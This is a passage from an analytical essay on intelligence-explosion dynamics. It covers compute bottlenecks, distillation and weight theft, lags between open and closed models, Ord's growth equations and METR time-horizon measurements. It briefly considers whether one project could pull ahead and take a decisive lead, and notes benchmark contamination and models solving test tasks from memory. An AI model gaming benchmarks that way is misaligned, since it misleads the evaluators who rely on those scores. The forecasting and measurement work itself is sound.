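All sides accept that chips are limited in the short run, but they disagree about what a laboratory most needs them for. Those who expect a software intelligence explosion mostly think good researchers are the scarce input. If they are right, the best use of a chip is to run another AI researcher, which can then find ways to need fewer experiments. The sceptical reading of Whitfill and Wu's results is that large experiments are scarce, so running another AI researcher takes chips away from the experiments that limit progress. Jones and Tonetti treat people as the scarce input, at least until AI can do the remaining tasks.

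The type of bottleneck affects whether one project could outgrow the others. If large experiments limit the pace of progress and σ is near zero, a laboratory with smarter AI but the same number of chips gains little, and the company with the most chips has the advantage. The laboratory also still depends on outside suppliers, so its crossover comes later. If researchers are scarce instead, a laboratory's own AI can do their work. The laboratory could then reach the crossover on the chips it already has, and a rival with just as many chips but weaker AI would fall further behind.

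## How fast knowledge and tools spread from the leading laboratories

A rival with weaker AI falls further behind only if it can't get the better AI or the methods behind it. Hanson read Bostrom's diagram as showing a project that shares nothing, and none of today's leading laboratories is that isolated. Their researchers publish some results and take jobs elsewhere. Some companies release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the model. Most sell access to their models, and customers can use the answers to train their own models. Spies or criminals might also steal the weights.

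### How methods and models get out

When a laboratory announces a breakthrough, its rivals learn that it is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes breakthroughs that others reproduced quickly. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, built a similar program within seven months. It scored about 80 percent on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. By one second-hand account, Anthropic took about two weeks.

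A rival that understood a new method immediately would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. Copying also hasn't replaced original research. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI have far less computing power than the leading laboratories, but they use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs.

Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, but they move both to and from the leading laboratories. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, while OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. The leaders can also study whatever their followers publish. If both sides gain equally from the same technique, a tenfold gap in computing power is still a tenfold gap, so Epoch AI doubts that publication and staff moves do much to help followers catch up.

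When a laboratory releases a model's weights, everyone gets a complete working model. But the most capable models of late 2026 have private weights, so released weights mostly spread the work of laboratories behind the leaders. Paid access immediately gives customers the abilities of a better model, but not the methods used to build it.

Theft could transfer a whole model at once, and it is the form of spread that outsiders know least about. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that the capabilities of the best unreleased models are especially hard to assess, so it is also hard to judge how much damage a thief could do with them.

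### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. It appeals to companies with few chips because they can pay for an expensive answer once and use it many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve an Alibaba model. The documents show that distillation has since spread from academic experiments into mainstream Chinese industry.

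It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model into smaller ones, which gives some evidence of how much capability distillation transfers. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition. A distilled model that uses about as many parameters per token scored 72.6 percent, but one about a twentieth of that size scored only 28.9 percent. The distillation used about 4 billion tokens of text. Epoch AI roughly estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models, so the amount of text is probably not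 the main limit on distillation.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power, though not ten times less. If the reduction were fourfold, distillation would account for two of the 3.3 doublings in a tenfold gap. That would make it the largest single factor but leave 1.3 doublings for engineering and algorithms to explain, so both sides of the dispute could be partly right.

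Distillation helps a company catch up with its rivals but is a poor way to overtake them. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Companies also can't distil a model that its developer refuses to sell.

### Measured lags

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index and finds the first day when a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind, because a lag measured up to the present grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better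 open model.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), customers could already pay to use Kimi on October 23, when it would have been only 52 days behind. Several other major open-weight releases since 2024 were two to six months behind on the day they came out. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch AI's own index, which combines many benchmarks, and found that open models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. An estimate from October 2025 was three months.

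The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result with its own tests. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI then tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three simulated networks built for practising attacks, where it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)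 concludes that the gap has broadly held.

Public benchmarks may make followers look closer to the leading laboratories than they are, since developers can prepare for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) checked a claim that GLM-5.2 was better at coding than Claude Opus 4.7. On a new test written by CAISI, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

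Chinese models as a group, both open and closed, have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The gap has varied between four and 14 months.

The leading closed developers are much closer to each other than open models are to them. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Open models' four-month lag corresponds to about 8 points, or 2 points a month. At that rate, Google's 3-point gap is roughly six weeks. The order depends on the index. Willison reports scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis that put Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

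A follower that stays the same number of months behind the leader is improving as fast as the leader did at that level. While the leader's growth rate is steady, both grow at the same rate, as in the earlier spillover calculation where a project never overtakes the rest. Copying isn't the only possible cause, since followers also buy better chips and have their own ideas. Whatever the cause, no laboratory has been outgrowing its rivals as Bostrom's scenario of a single dominant project requires.

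### The same lag at a faster pace

A steady lag stops being reassuring when progress accelerates. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 152 in December 2025 to 174 in November 2026, which again is about 2 points a month. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. Suppose that a follower continues to reach every level exactly four months after the leader:

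| Leader's pace, compared with 2026 | Gap after four months at that pace | Lag that would keep the gap at 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 8 points | 4 months |
| Twice as fast | 16 points | 2 months |
| Ten times as fast | 80 points | 12 days |

On a chart of lags in months, the follower would seem to be keeping up in all three cases. But in the last case, the gap in index points would equal more than three years of progress at 2 points a month. To stay only 8 points behind, the follower would have to match each advance within 12 days. It couldn't do that by training a new model from scratch unless training had also become much faster.

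Conversely, if bottlenecks halved the leader's pace, the same four-month lag would eventually mean a gap of only 4 points.

### Tools that outsiders don't have yet

The measured lags start on the day the public can first use a model, but its developer has usually been using it for some time by then. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), leading companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a company might keep some models for itself permanently. Raschka also says that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

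A four-month gap between public releases could therefore understate the leader's actual lead. If the leader uses a model for three months before releasing it and the follower releases its own after one month, the leader is six months ahead. If both wait equally long, the gap between releases equals the actual lead.

Early access matters most when the model can do AI research, because its developer then has better tools than anyone else. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with such models. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models internal and a fifth expected a public release. One participant suggested that companies would keep their largest models away from rivals who might distil them, and sell their own cheaper, distilled versions instead.

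In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. The partners used it to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model despite having no intention of releasing it to the public. Rivals therefore knew what the model could do but couldn't train on its answers.

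This advantage lasted only months. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that freely available models had already closed the gap. That was somewhat early, since even GLM-5.3 later scored 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. But by the end of September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that models with similar abilities had arrived. The restriction gave defenders about five months, and it didn't stop a company with much less computing power from getting close.

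Companies also lose money by waiting. Willison quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that laboratories recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period. Google limited Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners for only about two weeks before releasing it publicly in October.

Companies have released some AI models late in the EU and UK, or not at all. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 releases, examines these cases. A researcher in London may therefore have weaker tools for a while than one in San Francisco, even if both are willing to pay.

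### Chips don't spread like ideas

Computing power stays unequal even when ideas spread quickly, because many laboratories can use the same method at once but two can't use the same chip at the same moment. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

The differences between companies are at least as large. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A November estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while the amount of new computing power added worldwide grows about 2.5-fold. The two companies'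 shares of the world's computing power are therefore probably rising, although spending isn't the same as computing power.

Despite this, the followers have so far stayed within months of the leaders. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap has stayed fairly steady because the overall gap in computing power hasn't changed much. It considers the gap between China and the United States unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of American export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. If computing power limits research, as many sceptics of a software explosion believe, leaked methods would give poorer laboratories only limited help.

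### Bostrom's comparison with bombs and rockets

Bostrom expected the delays between competing AI projects to be similar to those in earlier technology races. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. The United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957.

Present lags in AI are at the short end of this range. Open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months, roughly as long as the United States took to follow the Soviet Union in launching a satellite, and the gaps between the leading closed developers are even shorter. No current lag in AI is close to the four years the Soviet Union took to match the American atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, but it still had to build reactors and produce its own plutonium. Someone who steals a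 model's weights needs only enough chips to run it.

Bostrom compares the lag between projects with the length of the takeoff, so short lags don't refute his argument. If the takeoff lasts a few days, a project six weeks behind will still be below human level when the leader finishes. If it lasts a year, a project four months behind will be going through its own takeoff during the last eight months of the leader's. Today's lags make a single dominant project unlikely in a slow takeoff, leave the question open in a moderate one, and hardly matter in a fast one.

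### If the leader becomes more secretive

All of these lags come from a period in which laboratories sell their best models within months and publish enough for others to follow. A laboratory that had just automated its research could stop doing both. Rivals then couldn't distil its newest model, and they might not know which breakthrough to look for. Knowledge could still spread through staff moves and theft, but staff moves would pass on less once AI systems were making most of the discoveries. Epoch AI adds that the leaders could run more of the best AI researchers than their rivals, which could widen the gap even if their advantage in computing power stayed the same.

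Chan and colleagues warn that much of this could happen without outsiders noticing, because companies use the relevant systems internally first. They also say the spread of technology could help prevent one company or state from becoming too powerful. It can do so only while the leader has reasons to keep sharing.

Leading laboratories currently release their models mainly to make money, but if *r* is above 1, the leader might lose less by going a few months without sales than by helping its rivals. We can't infer from current lags whether it would release or withhold its models, because no company has yet been in that position.

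## How the growth law and the unit of measurement shape the curve

A four-month lead can be a small or enormous advantage, depending on how steeply the leader's capability rises. Much of that steepness comes from two choices modellers make before looking at any data: the equation that links a system's capability to its rate of improvement, and the unit for the vertical axis. Bostrom put no numbers on that axis.

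### Growth as a power of capability

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examines the equations in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He starts from one that many models of AI improving AI reduce to:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}$$

Here *A* is capability and *k* is a constant. The exponent *p* describes how much more quickly a more capable system improves. If *p* is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the rate of improvement, so the percentage growth rate falls over time. At exactly 1, the percentage stays constant and growth is exponential. Above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and growth is singular, meaning that it would exceed every finite level before some date. With capability starting at 1, that date is

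$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{k\,(p-1)}$$

Suppose a system's initial pace is one doubling a year:

| *p* | Shape of the curve | Years to become 1,000 times as capable | Years until the curve goes vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | 1,441 | never |
| 0.5 | Square of time | 88 | never |
| 1 | Exponential | 10 | never |
| 1.1 | Hyperbola | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| 2 | Hyperbola | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Only the last two curves reach infinity in a finite time, but over the first thousandfold gain, the curve for *p* = 1.1 is much closer to an exponential than to the curve for *p* = 2.

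The research equation fits this pattern when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Its exponent is then 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when *r* is above 1. Ord points out that *A* usually stands for computing efficiency, so the equation describes a growing number of equally clever AI workers. He calls this a labour explosion, and notes that nobody has properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. The efficiency model may still be a useful lower bound, because a laboratory could also use its AI workers to make better ones.

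### Faster than exponential without going vertical

With powers of *A*, any growth that is faster than exponential eventually goes vertical. That is a peculiarity of powers. Ord's counterexample multiplies capability by its own logarithm:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\ln A$$

The percentage growth rate is now ln *A*, which rises forever but very slowly. To solve the equation, let *B* be ln *A*. Then *dB*/*dt* equals *B*, so the logarithm of capability grows exponentially, and capability itself grows as an exponential of an exponential:

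$$A(t) = A_0^{\,e^{t}}$$

This curve overtakes every ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date. The table compares it with two other laws. All three systems start at a capability of 2 and a pace of one doubling a year.

| Years | Rate proportional to *A* | Rate equal to *A* ln *A* | Rate proportional to *A*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 1.4 | 5.3 | 17 | 68 |
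| 2 | 8 | 168 | vertical since 1.44 |
| 3 | 16 | 1.1 million | |

After a year, the two faster systems are too close for any realistic measurement to tell them apart, but less than six months later, the curve for one of them has become vertical.

For any law *dA*/*dt* = *f*(*A*), the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is

$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If the integral is finite, the curve goes vertical. Whether it is finite depends on *f* at every level of capability, so a short stretch of the curve isn't enough to tell. An estimate of *r* above 1 is some evidence for singular growth, but it describes only the range of capability that the data cover. Ord describes a system whose monthly growth rises from 10 percent to 20 percent and then 30 percent. If the pattern continued, the system would be about 310 times as capable after a year, but its curve would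 never go vertical.

Growth like *A* ln *A* could arise if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from each other. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this law for a similar reason. Ord thinks this law would matter little if improvement were continuous, because a slight increase in the difficulty of finding ideas would rule it out. But he shows that growth without a vertical asymptote becomes much more likely once the model accounts for the time each improvement takes.

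### The time around the loop

The equations so far assume that every gain immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, a better training method helps only after someone has trained a model with it. Ord calls the time for one trip around this feedback loop the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear reactions. Similarly, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, and the volume jumps once per trip around the loop.

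The loops in AI research have very different lengths. Engineers may need decades to replace today's machines for printing chips, and months to improve a model's main training run. An AI agent can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

Let *T*<sub>n</sub> be the length of the *n*th cycle and Δ*A*<sub>n</sub> the capability it adds. Growth is singular only if both of these hold:

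$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

For capability to grow without bound in a finite time, infinitely many cycles must fit into that time, and their total gain must be unbounded. If every cycle takes three months, the first condition fails because only four cycles fit into a year. Larger gains per cycle can't make up for this, because each gain is still finite.

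Solomonoff's 1985 model meets both conditions. As in Yudkowsky's calculation with Moore's law, the researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. The doublings in Solomonoff's model take two years, one year, six months and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

If nobody can design and build a new generation of computers in under three months, the cycles take 24 months, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 and so on. After four years the computers are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast, and from then on their speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 every year.

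The first condition requires more than cycles that get arbitrarily short. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that cycles that shrink in proportion to 1/*n*² meet it, but cycles that shrink in proportion to 1/*n* do not.

Singular growth need not be fast, however, as two of Ord's examples show. We assume here that the first cycle takes a year and capability starts at 1. In the first example, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. Growth never goes vertical, but after four cycles, or 25 months, capability is a 620-digit number. In the second, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds 1/*n* to capability. Growth does go vertical, but only after about a century, and after 25 months the system is three times as capable as when it started. For anyone worried about the next few years, the first system is more alarming. Ord also warns that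 a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year.

Forecasts mostly give doubling times, which depend on both the length of a cycle and the size of its gain. A laboratory that trains a new model every three months might get a twofold gain, then a fourfold gain, then a sixteenfold gain. Its doubling time would fall from three months to about three weeks, while its generation time, the length of each cycle, would stay at three months. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

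### From explosion to plateau

Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they can't, and each cycle multiplies capability by about the same factor, an intelligence explosion would pass through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work. Cycles get shorter, so the growth rate climbs and the curve is steeper than any exponential.
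3. Cycles reach their minimum length. Growth continues at a constant percentage, far above the human pace.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The simplest equation for the last two phases is the logistic curve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1-\frac{A}{K}\right)$$

When *A* is small compared with the ceiling *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As *A* approaches *K*, the bracket shrinks to zero.

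Even a real intelligence explosion could stop at a level that is impressive but far below the limits of intelligence. Neural networks may be less capable than the best possible design for the same chips, and silicon chips may fall short of what physics allows. The system might also lack data on subjects nobody has written about.

During the third phase, a follower three cycles behind the leader stays behind by the same factor. Once the leader plateaus, the follower can catch up, unless better chips or data give the leader a higher ceiling. To gain a permanent advantage from its own explosion, the leader would have to use its lead before then.

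### One record, three shapes

People who agree on which of two AI systems is more capable may still disagree on how much more capable it is. In chess, the usual measure of the gap between two players is the difference in their Elo ratings. A rating is a logarithm of a more basic quantity, called strength in the Bradley–Terry model. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain strength as a number of lottery tickets. Each player puts their tickets into a box, and the owner of the ticket drawn wins the game. A player with ten times as many tickets as the opponent therefore wins ten games for every one they lose, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points.

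Suppose a program gains 100 Elo points a year on an opponent that never improves, and ignore draws:

| Years | Rating lead | Wins for every loss | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 percent |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 90.9 percent |
| 8 | 800 | 100 | 99.0 percent |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9 percent |

All three columns describe the same program, but its rating rises in a straight line, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its share of games won levels off.

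The choice of unit weakens one piece of evidence for diminishing returns. Each doubling of a chess program's computing power adds about the same number of rating points, which looks like diminishing returns. Measured in odds of winning, however, each doubling multiplies the program's strength by about the same factor, so the returns look less clearly diminishing. We can't tell from chess programs which description is right for AI research, because that depends on what a stronger program is worth.

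Whether growth is faster than exponential thus depends on the unit. Ord shows that singular growth, in which a quantity goes to infinity on some date, is less sensitive to the unit. The quantity's logarithm goes to infinity on the same date, so switching between ratings and strengths can't create or remove a vertical asymptote, although switching to a measure with an upper limit can remove one.

### When a measure goes to infinity

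Engineers often describe reliability by the mean time between failures. As a machine makes fewer mistakes, this time gets longer, and if the machine stops making mistakes altogether, the time becomes infinite, even though accuracy has only reached 100 percent. Ord compares this with an early mathematical description of a black hole, which seemed to have a singularity at its edge until physicists showed that the singularity came from their choice of coordinates.

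He thinks METR's time horizon behaves in a similar way. A simple model, which Fogelson and colleagues also use, treats a task as *n* steps that must all succeed. If the AI fails at each step with probability ε, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose that each step takes a person one minute, and that the AI's error rate starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth of a percentage point every month:

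| Month | Steps done correctly | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 percent | 1.2 hours |
| 5 | 99.5 percent | 2.3 hours |
| 9 | 99.9 percent | 11.5 hours |
| 10 | 100 percent | infinite |

If the error rate falls in a straight line, the time horizon grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Real error rates tend to fall by a steady percentage and never reach zero, in which case the horizon grows exponentially.

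An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested. The system might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. The horizon measures a duration, not a speed, so a longer one doesn't necessarily shorten the cycles that singular growth depends on.

This matters for forecasts that extrapolate the horizon. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) accepts that artificial general intelligence would arguably have an infinite horizon, so the trend should eventually become faster than exponential. But the data provide little evidence of when that will happen or how sharp the change will be. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing the one parameter for this effect can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

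Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling of the time horizon can thus hide changes in how much the systems improved.

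### Whether the leader pulls away

The choice of unit also affects comparisons between projects. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer that spends exponentially more on training each year with one on a fixed budget, which benefits only from cheaper chips and shared methods. The gap between them eventually shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper limit. On a measure without one, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, which is itself extremely slow.

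Suppose that two developers' systems each fail at 16 percent of one-hour tasks. The leader halves its failure rate every year, and the follower every two years:

| Year | Leader's success rate | Follower's success rate | Leader's time horizon, as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 percent | 84 percent | 1 |
| 2 | 96 percent | 92 percent | 2 |
| 4 | 99 percent | 96 percent | 4 |
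| 8 | 99.94 percent | 99 percent | 16 |

The difference in year 8 will matter a great deal to a laboratory that wants to automate a long research project, but hardly at all to a customer who needs an hour of bookkeeping.

The same question applies to Epoch AI's index, where open models have stayed about 8 points behind. Fogelson and colleagues cite research in which a capability scale built from many benchmarks rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power. If Epoch AI's points work this way, a constant gap in points means a constant ratio between the models' computing power, while the absolute difference keeps growing.

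A measure without a limit seems more relevant to the dispute between Bostrom and Hanson, because a project that tries to take over has to beat its rivals rather than pass a fixed test. Any cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, but it still loses to a better chess engine. Some dangerous abilities, however, have a fixed threshold, such as being good enough to guide a novice through making a weapon. If methods keep spreading, followers will eventually reach that threshold too, however far ahead the leader is by then.

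### Who the humans are

A time horizon expresses an AI's ability in human working time, so it depends on whose time the testers measured. The people METR timed are quite different from Bostrom's representative adult. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

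METR generally gives these people the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It doesn't specify on that page whether their tools include AI assistants. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks of the tasks.

These workers are much more skilled than the average adult, but they know less about the task than the people who would normally do it. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can replace two hours of that employee's work.

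The choice of people and method changes the measured horizon considerably. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that includes the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. METR (2026) reported the effect of enlarging its task set in January, and METR (2026) described correcting a statistical mistake in March.

| Change | Effect |
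|---|---|
| Count people's failed attempts as well | Horizons 28 to 47 percent longer |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons up to 2.3 times as long or as short |
| Use the larger set of tasks | One version of GPT-4 down 57 percent, GPT-5 up 55 percent |
| Correct the statistical mistake | Recent models down by up to 20 percent |

The trend is more robust than the individual figures. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. However, the larger set of tasks shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better workers, a possible bias that remains untested.

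People also fail at long tasks, which a fixed 50 percent threshold doesn't take into account. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than METR's human workers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months by METR's method over the same period. A related post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, gives a figure equal to more than 800,000 years. But if properly motivated people would do twice as well on the longest tasks, the same method gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes. The horizon is the point where the AI and human reliability curves cross, so when the curves are nearly parallel, a small shift in either one moves it a long way.

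### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly about software, with clear goals and automatic scoring. In its January note, METR put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and guessed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that solutions to about a third of the tasks in one major part of the original test are in models' training data, so some successes may have come from memory.

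METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests for AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction involves this kind of judgement.

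The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a different human comparison. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that a human professional has already completed. Evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where it is. The freelancers were doing real jobs rather than rushing through a test, so their work is closer to what a client would normally receive.

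The standard is the finished product. If a freelancer with newer AI tools could now do the same job better or in half the time, the score wouldn't change. An AI could therefore reach 100 percent on the index and still be worse than freelancers working at that time.

### When the humans have AI too

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how quickly a baseline can change as people's tools improve. In this pilot experiment, METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them each eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training program. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

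If the time needed for other tasks fell by the same factor, a horizon measured against people with up-to-date tools would grow far more slowly than METR's. For example, if an AI's horizon doubles against a fixed baseline while AI help makes the comparison workers 1.8 times as fast, its horizon against those assisted workers grows by only 11 percent. A moving baseline is better than a fixed one for judging how much a company would gain by letting the AI work alone.

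One way of comparing AI agents with humans may eventually stop working. People have usually overtaken agents when both had a large enough budget, so testers can look for the budget at which the two perform equally well. In a July review of such measures, METR (2026) points out that no such budget exists once the agent wins at every budget. Testers could still compare how much each spends to reach the same result. If a person needs $1,000 for a job that an agent does for $10, the ratio is 100, and it can keep growing.

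*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) considers the most extreme moving baseline, in which observers speed up along with the rest of their society. These observers may not see an explosion at all. In Solomonoff's example, the AI researchers think twice as fast after each doubling, so every cycle feels like two years to them. They would see computers improve at the same steady pace forever, while people still thinking at the original speed would see all of it happen within four years.

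## How near AI development is to the crossover

An AI system passes the crossover when its own work does more to improve it than everyone else's work does. Nobody measures this directly. AI companies and outside evaluators publish many figures that bear on it, but people often confuse four quantities:

- the share of a laboratory's code that AI writes
- individual productivity, meaning how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it
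- the speed-up factor, which compares the laboratory's overall rate of progress with and without help from AI
- the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, above which progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips

A high value on one measure doesn't guarantee a high value on another. AI could write all of a laboratory's code and still hardly speed up its work if the researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

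### What a speed-up factor implies

The speed-up factor is the closest of these to the crossover. If AI makes a laboratory's progress *m* times as fast, the laboratory would make only 1/*m* of that progress without it. The share that depends on AI is therefore

$$1-\frac{1}{m}$$

| Speed-up factor *m* | Share of progress that depends on AI |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17 percent |
| 1.5 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent |
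| 3 | 67 percent |
| 10 | 90 percent |

On this reading, a laboratory reaches the crossover when *m* is 2. This favors AI, because some of the progress depends on people and AI working together. If people alone would make half of the progress and AI alone would make a tenth, the people still matter more, because removing them would reduce progress by nine-tenths, compared with half for removing the AI.

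Chips and data also still come largely from other companies and other people, whose growing contribution Bostrom's inequality counts on the world's side.

### Experiments with programmers

In an experiment in the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2025) found that the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed it was making them faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the gap between perceived and measured speed is still a good reason to distrust surveys about how much AI speeds up work.

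In February, METR (2026) described a second experiment, which began in August 2025. It covered more than 800 tasks and included 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. The returning developers now took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones took 4 percent less. Both margins of error include no effect.

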